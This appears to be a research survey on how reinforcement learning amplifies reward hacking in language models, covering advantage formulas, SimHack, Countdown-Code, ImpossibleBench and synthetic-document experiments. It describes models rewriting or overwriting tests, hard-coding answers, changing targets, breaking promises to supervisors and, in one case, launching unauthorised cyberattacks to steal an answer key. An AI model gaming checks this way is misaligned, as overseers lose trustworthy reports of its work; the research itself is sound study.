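With 64 rollouts, the formula gives these values:

| Rewarded rollouts out of 64 | Advantage of each rewarded rollout | Advantage of each unrewarded rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.94 | −0.13 |
| 4 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 16 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 32 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 63 | 0.13 | −7.94 |

If all 64 rollouts earn the reward, or none do, the group has no differences in reward for the model to learn from. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives the same advantage in terms of the pass rate and shows that the update for a task scales with √(pass rate × (1 − pass rate)), which is greatest when half the rollouts pass.

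A lone hack among 64 rollouts therefore gets an advantage of about 7.9. If 31 other rollouts had solved the task honestly, the hack and each honest solution would get an advantage of 1. With an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the lone hack's advantage would be only about twice as large as in the half-successful group (0.98 against 0.5), rather than eight times.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proved that GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards converges to a higher success probability than the model had at the start. Any output that passes the checker counts as a success, so the proof doesn't show whether the improvement comes from better solutions or more hacks.

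### Honest ability as a brake on hacking

If this account is right, hacking should spread more easily on tasks the model rarely solves. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this on math problems. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with another language model as the judge. Such judges sometimes accept junk, like a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. To make junk answers common enough to study, they first mixed some into the model's fine-tuning data.

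They then ran reinforcement learning on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight tries, and on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, the model learned to exploit the judge only on the hard problems, and it did so only on the easy problems in none of the pairs (p = 0.031 after correction for multiple tests). An accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as large an advantage on the hard problems as on the easy ones. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, likewise found that including easier problems in training can reduce reward hacking in a coding environment where a 4-billion-parameter model could overwrite its tests.

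In experiments by the AI company Prime Intellect, tasks that were too easy sped up reward hacking, as did tasks that were too hard. For *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the company trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write short texts that satisfied up to nine stated rules, such as using no commas, and gave it a hidden reward for including an unrelated word, "silver". When the model had to satisfy every rule to earn anything for the visible task, which it almost never managed, half of its texts contained "silver" by step 38. When only the easiest rule counted, which the model always satisfied, reaching half took 47 steps. It took 77 steps with seven rules and partial credit, which left the model room to improve at the visible task.

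The result for very easy tasks probably depends on how the two rewards combine. Prime Intellect added the hidden reward to the visible one, so a model that satisfied every rule could still get more reward by writing "silver". With a pass/fail test, a model that solves the problem gets nothing extra for exploiting the test, so easy problems should slow test-harness exploitation even if they speed up other kinds of reward hacking, such as padding an answer to please a judge.

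Honest solutions and hacks also compete directly. Suppose a model solves a task honestly with probability g, hacks it with probability h and otherwise fails, with one adjustable parameter for each outcome. Following the gradient of the average reward then changes the ratio of hacks to honest solutions at the rate

d/dt log(h/g) = (1 − g − h)(h − g).

Reinforcement learning favors whichever is more common at the start, honest solutions or hacks. If the model solves a task honestly in 20% of its attempts and hacks it in 2%, honest solutions become dominant. On a harder task that it solves honestly in only 1% of its attempts, hacks would become dominant at the same 2% starting rate.

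A real model uses the same parameters for many behaviours. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition that covers this. Let q be the share of rewarded answers that are hacks. Let s_H, s_G and s_N be the directions in parameter space that raise the log-probability of hacks, correct answers and rejected answers the fastest. The share q grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

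The term containing q is never negative and grows with q if the directions stay the same, so hacks reinforce themselves more as they become more common. The dot product is positive if changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. In the three-parameter model above, the dot product is −1 and the other term is 2q, so hacks increase their share of rewarded answers only once that share exceeds half.

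In practice the threshold can be much lower. Honest ability slows hacking, but hacks can still take over from a small minority of the rewarded answers. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, the weakest junk pattern that took hold began with about two accepted answers in every 256, or 0.75%, while the original model's honest success rate on those problems was 16.6%. This is likely because the same junk works on every problem, so rewarding it on one problem raises its probability on all the others, while an honest solution to one problem may help little with the next.

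### Whether a higher starting rate means earlier hacking

The simplest prediction is that a model that hacks more at the start will reach onset sooner. Prime Intellect's results fit this prediction well. In a version of its experiment without the stated rules, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run gave a hidden reward for a different word.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
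|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Prime Intellect concludes that a hack's initial rarity delays it but does not prevent it. However, the starting rates of the rarest words are imprecise. Every percentage in the table matches a whole number of stories out of 640, so "Tuesday", "copper" and "ocean" may have appeared in only one, two and three stories, respectively. The words also differ in how easily they fit into a forest story. A story can mention a copper key without changing much else, but Prime Intellect found that rewarding "Tuesday" changed the model's stories more broadly.

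Lyu and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the starting rates themselves. They fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers, but replaced some of these with 14 kinds of junk, each at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the data. They rotated the doses across three versions of the model, so that each kind appeared at every dose. Before reinforcement learning, they measured how often the model produced each kind and how often the judge accepted it. With 256 rollouts per step, the expected number of rewarded junk answers of one kind is

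exposure = 256 × (rate of production) × (rate of acceptance).

In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model learned to exploit the judge. The junk pattern that took hold first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, the highest acceptance rate in 6, and the highest production rate in only 2. Doubling a pattern's exposure roughly halved the time it took to take hold, as expected if a pattern needs a fairly fixed number of rewards to spread. Patterns received between 234 and 804 rewards before taking hold.

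Without the junk in its fine-tuning data, the model did not learn to exploit the judge within 300 steps. It had produced junk in only 19 of 174,760 answers before training. At that rate, a 300-step run would contain about eight junk answers, far too few to learn from even if the judge accepted them all. This is compatible with Prime Intellect's claim that rare hacks just take longer to learn, since "Tuesday" was about 15 times as common as the junk at the start.

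This is good evidence that earlier training data can affect which hack a model learns, though it comes from fine-tuning in which junk made up about a quarter of the examples. The team got the same result in six more runs in which junk made up only 3% to 3.8% of the data. There is weaker evidence (p = 0.056) that a higher dose makes a given pattern more likely to take hold at all. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often later overtook the first, so the starting rate can determine which hack appears first but not necessarily which one the model ends up using. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning amplifies hacking that fine-tuning has already introduced.

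### SimHack and the training recipe

Lyu and colleagues compared hacks under nearly identical conditions, but the starting rate predicts much less when conditions vary. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) covers 325 reinforcement learning runs from 33 training recipes, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. Each recipe specifies the starting model, the problems and their order, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per problem.

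The models solved programming problems from the website LeetCode in environments with one of two loopholes. In one, the prompt said that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution but didn't show the function, so the model could write its own version that passed any solution. In the other, the model could hard-code the answers to the examples in the prompt.

Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher initial hacking rate can take much longer to reach onset, the point at which it hacks in half of the rollouts, than one with a lower rate. Onset also varied widely when they kept the starting model fixed and changed the order of the problems, the number of rollouts or the learning rate. The initial hacking rate can't explain those differences because it was the same each time.

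SimHack is a simulator that predicts onset for a recipe without training the model on it. Instead of modelling billions of parameters, it tracks how likely each kind of behaviour is on each problem. A prediction works as follows:

1. The researchers sample the starting model many times on each problem, 1,024 times in the test-overwriting environment. The shares of correct, hacking and other answers form the problem's behaviour state.
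2. SimHack selects the problems that the recipe schedules for the next step and draws the planned number of rollouts at random from their states.
3. It compares each rollout's reward with the others for the same problem, much as GRPO does.
4. It updates the states of all the problems, including those not in the step, using parameters that it learned from earlier real runs.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the run ends and records the onset. Repeating the whole simulation 100 times gives a range of likely onsets.

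In simplified form, the update for the states S after a batch of rollouts B is

S_{t+1} ∝ α(B_t) ⊙ S_t + β(B_t),

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The α term strengthens or weakens behaviours that the model already shows on a problem. The β term can add a behaviour, so a successful hack on one problem can start hacking on another. To learn α and β, the researchers fit the simulator to the step-by-step records of a few real runs.

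For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to 10 runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model and predicted onset for the larger model under eight new recipes. They had run each recipe 10 times, and they repeatedly split those runs in half, using five as the truth and the other five as a baseline prediction. SimHack's predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for the baseline. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the recipes was 0.85 for SimHack and 0.67 for the baseline.

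Of the eight recipes, the one with the lowest learning rate makes both errors look smaller. Both methods had zero error on it, most likely because typical runs never reached onset and were all assigned the last step as a placeholder. Without this recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. The rank correlations are also imprecise with so few recipes, but SimHack predicts surprisingly well for a simulator fitted to a much smaller model. Its 10 reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model took.

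Two sets of five real runs with the same model and recipe typically had median onsets that differed by about 25%. So if a researcher trained two models on different data mixtures and ran reinforcement learning once on each, a 20% difference in onset could easily be chance.

SimHack might help here by simulating many runs from each model's measured starting state. But all eight recipes in the main test used the same starting model. It is unclear whether the learned updates would hold for models with different pretraining data, because the data could also change how readily a hack spreads from one problem to another.

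Deng and colleagues also found that hacking began earlier with more rollouts per problem, as the discovery formula predicts. Part of this effect arises because onset is measured in steps, and a step with 64 rollouts per problem contains four times as many attempts as a step with 16. Hacking also began earlier when easy problems came first than under many other orders. Easy problems slow hacking, but this order leaves the difficult problems, for which honest solutions are rare, together at the end. The team used SimHack to choose four other orders, which delayed onset in real training by 96.6% on average compared with four standard ones.

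In the environment with visible examples, most early solutions that passed only the examples were ordinary mistakes. Hard-coded answers were much rarer, but they eventually dominated training. Researchers measuring the effect of a data mixture therefore need to count the specific exploits that can spread across tasks.

### What reinforcement learning adds

The starting rate and the recipe explain how a hack spreads, but reinforcement learning can also change a model's behaviour more broadly. In August 2026, Anthropic researchers described Hacker-Opus, an experimental model they had trained with large-scale reinforcement learning in environments they knew were hackable. In simulated tests, the starting checkpoint never carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, but Hacker-Opus did so to steal an answer key. Hacker-Opus still seemed well behaved when there was no grader to satisfy.

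Both versions had the same pretraining, so pretraining data alone can't explain the difference, though the data could still have influenced how the model responded to the later training.

Researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research followed a related tendency, reward-seeking, through a single training run. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what the model believes its grader rewards. The team's post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), distinguishes this from reward hacking. A model might reward hack by habitually skipping difficult tests without any notion of a grader, while a reward-seeking model might behave perfectly if it believes the grader rewards that.

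To measure it, the team used synthetic document fine-tuning to give two copies of a model opposite beliefs. One copy trained on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other trained on documents in which the two are reversed. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then turned out to need it to finish a coding task.

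The team ran this test on checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. These are the shares of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards task completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

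A set of coding tests makes it less likely that the late checkpoint behaved differently only because it was better at absorbing facts from the documents. In these tests, the documents described authorities with conflicting preferences about style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The model's tendency to side with the grader rose over training, but its responses to conflicts between other authorities changed comparatively little. However, the strength of the trend varied between tests, and all the checkpoints came from one run.

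The experiment also suggests that documents and reinforcement learning can strengthen each other's effects. The same pair of document sets changed the late checkpoint's behaviour almost five times as much as the early one's. However, the team added the documents after reinforcement learning, while pretraining documents come before it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues showed that documents about reward hacking can increase or decrease hacking itself.

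Even if reinforcement learning can create a tendency to cheat, earlier training against cheating might protect a model. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They wrote sets of rules that included never gaming an evaluation. In one version, they told the model that it must follow the rules because its constitution assigned them, and in another they justified the rules by appealing to American interests. They taught each version to a separate copy of the model through synthetic documents, example answers and reinforcement learning.

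Both copies and the original model then went through 50 steps of reinforcement learning in coding environments that rewarded hacking. Khursheed and colleagues measured hacking on programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass the tests only by cheating. The original model's hacking rate rose from 3% to 38%. The copy with assigned rules reached 52%, and the copy with justified rules reached 13%.

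Khursheed and colleagues found that the gap between 52% and 13% was no larger than the variation between repeated runs, so it is not clear evidence that the justification had an effect. The averages cover only two usable runs for the assigned rules and three for the justified ones. The experiment does show that both copies learned to hack despite their earlier training. When the team instead used coding tasks with protected tests, the two copies hacked 0.5% and 6.4% of the time, so the increase came mainly from rewarding hacks rather than from reinforcement learning on code in general.

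The earlier training still had some effect outside code. After all three models had learned to hack in code, the two copies hacked about half as often as the original on short written tasks that are easy to cheat on, such as a thank-you note scored by how often it uses words like "grateful".

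## Comparing existing models: do code-specialised models cheat more?

If reinforcement learning amplifies hacks that a model already produces occasionally, models with different pretraining should differ in how readily they learn to cheat. The easiest way to look for such a difference is to put existing models through the same reinforcement learning. Pairs like Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder are the most useful, because Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Coder by training Qwen2.5 further on mostly code.

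### A puzzle in two files

*Countdown-Code*, by a team based mainly at the University of Michigan, gives a model an arithmetic puzzle in two Python files. `solution.py` contains numbers, a target and an empty slot for an expression. `test.py` contains a function that checks whether the expression uses every number exactly once and reaches the target. The model has to return both files, so it can edit either.

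In one puzzle the numbers are 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target is 57. A valid solution exists (83 − 96/6 − 10), but two of the trained models failed to find it. One replaced the checking function with a version that always returns True. The other wrote 96 + 83 + 6 − 10, which equals 175, and changed the target to 175.

The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle. A rollout counts as a hack when the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. An arithmetic mistake can't produce that combination because the unedited test would catch it, so the team can count hacks exactly, without a judge. The team trained the models on the proxy reward plus a reward for correct formatting, and used the true reward only for measurement.

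### Eight models without demonstrations

The team ran reinforcement learning on eight Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack, and the other six got better at the puzzle instead. The eight models include two pairs of siblings:

| Size | General Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Learned to hack | Did not |
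| 7 billion parameters | Did not | Learned to hack |

One model in each column hacked, so this result gives no reason to think that extra code makes a model more likely to cheat, but it isn't good evidence against the idea either. The paper reports no error bars or repeat runs with different random seeds, so any of these four outcomes could be due to chance. The training recipe, which Deng and colleagues found to affect hacking strongly, also differed with model size. The team updated every parameter of the smaller models but trained only a small set of added parameters in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models.

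### Hacks in the fine-tuning data

Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's answers before reinforcement learning. To imitate this, the team collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these (roughly 190) were hacks. o4-mini hadn't been asked to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find an answer. Keeping only solutions that pass the test doesn't remove these hacks, because they pass it too.

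After fine-tuning on this set, the models hardly ever hacked, but hacking became common in most of the larger ones within about 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not hacked without the demonstrations, hacked 96% of the puzzles in the final evaluation.

Fine-tuning on thousands of worked solutions changes a model in many ways, so this result alone doesn't show that the 190 hacks were responsible. The team removed them, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the remaining solutions and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the true reward reached about 0.78, higher than with any other remedy they tried. This causal evidence comes from one model, but the gap is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it.

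The demonstrations also influenced which hack the model used. When the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model hacked, it nearly always overrode the checking function, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack without demonstrations, changed the target every time it hacked.

In a further experiment, the team held the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. These are the approximate hacking rates that three small models reached during reinforcement learning:

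| Model | 5% hacks in the data | 10% or 20% hacks in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |

Llama reached the same high rate with every dose, but more slowly with the lowest. At the 5% dose, the Coder model hacked about twice as often as the general model, which hacked 19% of the time. This is the study's best evidence that code specialisation matters, but at higher doses the two models hacked at about the same rate. The 19% is also hard to interpret because the general model hacked about 60% of the time with no demonstrations. The honest examples, which made up 95% of the set, may have made it better at the puzzle and so less dependent on cheating, or runs may vary so much that a difference of 20 points means little.

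The team concludes that the proportion of hacks drives the effect, and contrasts this with Souly and colleagues' finding that a nearly constant number of poisoned samples is enough to poison a model, whatever the size of the dataset. But in a set of 2,000 examples, 5%, 10% and 20% are also 100, 200 and 400 hacks, so the experiment can't show whether the proportion or the number matters.

In a rough comparison of two fine-tuning sets, fewer hacks had a larger effect when they made up more of the data. Llama-3.2-3B hacked about 80% of the time after training on 2,000 examples that included 100 hacks, but less than 20% of the time after training on 15,599 examples that included about 190. However, the larger set also contained about eight times as many honest solutions, and practice at solving the puzzle may have protected the model.

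### Model transcripts in earlier training data

Just before reinforcement learning, the models were fine-tuned on complete answers to the same task they would then practise, in the same format. A cheat in a pretraining corpus would rarely match the later task that closely, so we can't infer from these results how much it would matter.

They do give a rough idea of how much cheating model-written transcripts could add to the earlier stages. Some of Olmo 3's midtraining reasoning traces also came from o4-mini. If hacks made up 1.2% of the tokens in all the traces, the model would train on about 100 million tokens of cheating, or 0.1% of the midtraining mixture. The true figure is probably much lower, because most of the traces are answers to questions that have no test file to edit.

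The fixed-size experiment did not show whether the effect depends on the proportion of hacks or their number, so it is unclear whether such a small share matters. Trillions of other tokens would dilute the hacks almost to nothing if the proportion drives the effect, but a few hundred transcripts might be enough at any scale if the number does. Either way, a developer who reuses transcripts should check them against hidden tests or look for edits to the test files, since passing the visible tests is weak evidence that a transcript contains no hack.

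### Cheating on ordinary programming tasks

The team then tested whether the habit carried over to HumanEval and to harder problems from LeetCode. It showed each model up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. A monitor, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, flagged solutions that copied the visible answers or returned a constant chosen to satisfy them. The hacking rate is the flagged share of the solutions that passed the visible tests. After fine-tuning with the 1.2% of hacks and reinforcement learning on the puzzle, the rates were:

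| Model | HumanEval | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 10% |

The two Qwen2.5 models started at 4% and 3% on HumanEval, so training on the puzzle had a large effect on both. The hacks also took a new form. One problem asked for a function that returns the largest divisor of its input other than the input itself. The visible tests used only 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote a function that always returns 1. The team infers that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the grader, not just a trick with one file.

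The Coder model's 41% led the team to suggest that coding-specialised pretraining makes a model more susceptible to this kind of cheating. The evidence for this is very weak:

- The gap between the siblings is three percentage points. Even if every HumanEval problem contributed one solution that passed the visible tests, the standard error of the difference would be about five points.
- On LeetCode the order reverses, and the general model leads by four points.
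- The monitor and human annotators disagreed on 14% of the general model's HumanEval solutions and 4% of the Coder model's, so labelling errors alone could create or hide a gap of this size. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.63 and 0.65.

The rate can also mislead because it leaves out solutions that fail the visible tests. If training on arithmetic puzzles made a model worse at honest programming, the rate would rise even if the model cheated no more than before. The rate also misses any cheating that fails the visible tests. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, a benchmark that gives coding agents editable test files, found that Anthropic's Claude Code sometimes hard-coded a few expected answers and still failed the visible tests.

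Even a large, repeatable gap between Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5 wouldn't isolate the effect of code, because the Coder models had more training in total and their own post-training. The two may also have been at different stages of post-training. The team describes all eight models as instruction-tuned, but in its list of models it labels the general Qwen2.5 models "Instruct" and not the Coder ones.

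### A model that resisted, and then did not

Llama-3.1-8B was the only model of its size in *Countdown-Code* whose hacking rate stayed near zero even after fine-tuning on examples of hacking. *Countdown-Code* suggests that Llama's pretraining or post-training might explain this. If pretraining were responsible, Llama's pretraining data would be worth studying as a possible protection against reward hacking. But experiments in other environments make lasting resistance unlikely.

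Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and two other models with the same recipe. They first used about 47,000 synthetic documents that described ways to fool a test program, such as ending the process before any test can fail, and condemned these methods as misaligned. They then trained the models on ordinary conversations with any mention of hacking removed, and finally ran 500 steps of reinforcement learning on hard competition problems.

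All four models learned to hack. Llama did so mostly by ending the process early, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B started doing this later and did it less often. *Countdown-Code* found the opposite pattern, with the Coder model hacking without any demonstrations and Llama not hacking even with them.

The new ranking may partly reflect how Hu and colleagues counted cheating. Their main measure covers only the three exploits that the documents described. The Qwen models also hard-coded answers to the test cases. These answers passed even the stricter grader that the team used for auditing, because that grader ran the same inputs.

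Llama's honesty on the puzzle might have come from Meta's post-training. For the runs with documents, the team began with Meta's base model and did its own instruction tuning, so those runs would have lacked that protection. But Llama also learned to hack in other runs, where the team began with the instruction-tuned versions and described the exploits in the prompt. A prompt that forbade hacking delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it.

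The difficulty of solving the task honestly is a more likely explanation. In the runs with exploits in the prompt, the models almost never solved a problem honestly, so hacking was nearly the only source of reward. On the Countdown puzzle, models that didn't hack could still improve.

Whether Llama-3.2-3B learns to hack also depends on the task. It didn't learn to hack the puzzle without demonstrations, but Wu and Tang (2026) found in *From Rebound to Remedy* that it needed no demonstrations to learn to rewrite the tests for medium and hard LeetCode problems. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini didn't either, and the result held for both models in all five random seeds.

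The two models rewrote the tests in many of their first attempts. These hacks mostly failed because the new tests still checked the answer, and the models' solutions couldn't pass them. After about 10 steps, both models switched to honest solutions, which rarely worked because the problems were so hard. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail.

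When Wu and Tang switched to easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, but Llama, which solved fewer, still did. In another test, they limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, and the lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking. Because this test changed the honest reward without changing the model or its earlier data, it is good evidence that scarce honest reward causes the return to hacking.

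Pretraining data could still affect reward hacking through the model's capabilities, but the effect would depend on which tasks the developer chose for reinforcement learning. For example, a model pretrained on a lot of mathematics might be less likely to hack on number puzzles but still quickly learn to hack on LeetCode problems.

### Comparisons between finished models

Several benchmarks measure cheating in released models. None includes a pair of models that differ only in how much of their training data is code or mathematics, but one includes a pair with the same pretraining.

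*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks, such as searching logs or speeding up a program, where shortcuts were available. For example, one folder contained a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader. DeepSeek-V3 took a shortcut in 0.6% of cases (95% interval 0.1–2.6%) and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0–18.5%). The two models share their architecture and pretraining, but DeepSeek post-trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

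Post-training must therefore account for the difference of 13 points, which is more than four times the gap between the Qwen siblings on HumanEval. The benchmarks are too different for an exact comparison, but post-training can clearly outweigh a difference the size of the Qwen gap. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, similarly draws no general conclusion about model size from hacking rates that differ between models. Pretraining could still matter, since R1-Zero's reinforcement learning may have amplified tendencies that both DeepSeek models got from the same text.

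*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. This would be a good way to compare a code model with its general-purpose sibling, because neither model can cheat less just by solving more tasks honestly. But only one of the eight models tested, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, specialises in code, and the other seven don't include a general-purpose sibling.

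On the version with directly contradictory tests, Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests, as did Anthropic's general-purpose Claude models. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including objects that compare equal to anything. Zhong and colleagues also found that cheating depended heavily on the prompt. On one set of tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% of the time with a strict one that told it to stop and report flawed tests.

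*Artificial or Just Artful?* (Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui, 2025) compared OpenCoder, Qwen2.5-Coder and three general models, whose training data contained very different shares of code. OpenCoder was trained from scratch on 2.5 trillion tokens, 90% of them code. Each model attempted 148 hard programming tasks, sometimes with the tests in the prompt and an instruction not to use them.

Without the tests, the models solved between 15.5% and 24.4% of the tasks on the first try. When they could see the tests, they solved between 37.2% and 54.7%, whether or not the prompt forbade using them. Every model benefited, specialised or not. Using forbidden tests is a mild form of rule-breaking, because a test can clarify a vague instruction and a model can't easily ignore text in its prompt. OpenCoder also differs from the general models in many ways other than the share of code in its training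 data.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have varied the shares of code, mathematics and web text in pretraining and then measured reward hacking. The closest experiment changed the content of the pretraining data instead, and measured emergent misalignment.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an artificial language. Every task had two valid answers, such as the first or the last item in a sequence, and they arbitrarily labelled one "aligned" and the other "misaligned". They pretrained four models on data in which 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% or 100% of the examples had misaligned answers, then fine-tuned all four to give aligned answers. Finally, they trained each model for eight steps on misaligned answers to a single task in one domain and measured how often it gave misaligned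 answers elsewhere.

When the final training used an easy task, misaligned answers appeared in 15% to 18% of other cases, whatever the pretraining data. With a hard task, the rate rose from about 7% to about 15% as the share of misaligned answers in pretraining grew. Pretraining content can therefore affect how far misaligned behaviour spreads, even after fine-tuning has hidden the difference. But the trend comes from four small models, and choosing arbitrarily between two valid answers is very different from cheating on a test.

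Askin and colleagues say that repeating the experiment in natural language would take too much compute at the scale needed for statistically meaningful results. That is surely right for large models, but a small version looks feasible. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about 420 hours. Three mixtures with three random seeds each would take about 3,800 GPU-hours, less than 1% of what the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed before post-training.

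Researchers could avoid even that by reusing the six models that Aryabumi and colleagues trained on different shares of code. They could give all six the same post-training, followed by several runs of reinforcement learning with a grader the models can fool.

Finding a suitable task is difficult. The model trained without code scored zero on programming, so on a coding task it would seem not to cheat because it couldn't write a working hack. A fairer test would use short written tasks with a crude scoring rule that all six models could exploit without writing a program.

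## Adding documents that describe reward hacking

Several teams have added documents about reward hacking to a model's training data to test the effect of content rather than domain proportions. Most use synthetic document fine-tuning, which continues next-token training on articles, papers and posts that another language model wrote to convey chosen facts.

### How synthetic document fine-tuning works

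Hu and colleagues at Meta, whose coding models all learned to hack after this treatment, used a typical procedure:

1. The researchers write down the facts that they want the model to absorb. The Meta team used seven, one of which was that exploiting weaknesses in grading code is misaligned behaviour.
2. For each fact, a language model proposes 50 types of document that might mention it.
3. For each type, it proposes ten ideas for specific documents, which gives up to 7 × 50 × 10 = 3,500 combinations.
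4. It writes each document in full, as if for a world in which the facts are true. The Meta team repeated this step 20 times with fresh samples, discarded the failures and kept 49,152 documents.
5. The target model trains on the documents as plain text, as it would in pretraining, with no user or assistant turns.

Documents about reward hacking can describe how AI systems behave or how to carry out an exploit. A magazine article might report that a certain AI assistant cheats whenever it can, without mentioning a method. This could affect a model's propensity to hack by changing what it learns about how assistants like itself behave. A tutorial might explain how a submission can interfere with the tool that tests it, without mentioning how AI systems behave. This could give the model knowledge of exploits. Many corpora contain both kinds of statement, which makes it hard to tell which one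 changed the model.

### Documents about how Claude behaves

A January 2025 experiment by Hu and colleagues at Anthropic comes closest to isolating the effect of statements about behaviour. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two corpora that discuss reward hacking but never demonstrate it. In the "anti" corpus, Claude puts the user's intent first and never reward hacks, and following that intent is the most efficient way to earn reward. In the "pro" corpus, Claude puts reward first and hacks whenever it can. Both corpora use words related to AI and reward hacking about equally often, so exposure to the topic alone can't explain a difference between their effects.

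The team trained several pretrained models on each corpus three times over. The pro corpus had 149.9 million tokens, compared with 92.3 million in the anti corpus, because the team added three facts to it that link the pursuit of reward to hacking. The difference probably matters little, since most of the change in behaviour came within the first 59 million tokens of training.

The main test used requests that invite a shortcut, such as a request for a persuasive review of a phone, where the hack is to exaggerate its features and play down its faults. The prompt included examples of good behaviour. These are the hacking rates for the two most capable models:

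| Model | Before the documents | After the anti corpus | After the pro corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, the largest of an internal series | 4.7% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 2.9% | 7.2% |

The results were less consistent for smaller models. The pro corpus did not increase hacking in model L, and the anti corpus did not reduce it in the smallest model, which often gave incoherent answers. Some of the criteria for a hack are also so loose that a well-behaved model would sometimes meet them, for example by writing pretentiously about a painting.

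Training on the documents also made the models somewhat less capable, including at writing correct Python. A weaker model has more to gain from cheating, so lost ability might explain some of the increase in hacking after training on the pro corpus, but not the decrease after training on the anti corpus.

The model's private reasoning changed more than its behaviour. The share of XL's responses that included reasoning about how to maximise reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3% after training on the pro corpus. It also rose to 2.2% after training on the anti corpus, probably because some of those documents argue that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward.

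The team also tested a more blatant hack. It gave Haiku simple Python problems along with the grading code, which contained a loophole and comments pointing it out. Each version of Haiku had first gone through brief reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of its answers. The version trained on the pro corpus tried to overwrite the grading code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the version without documents and 0.01% for the version trained on the anti corpus. Only the pro version succeeded, in 0.03% of cases.

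### What post-training removed and what came back

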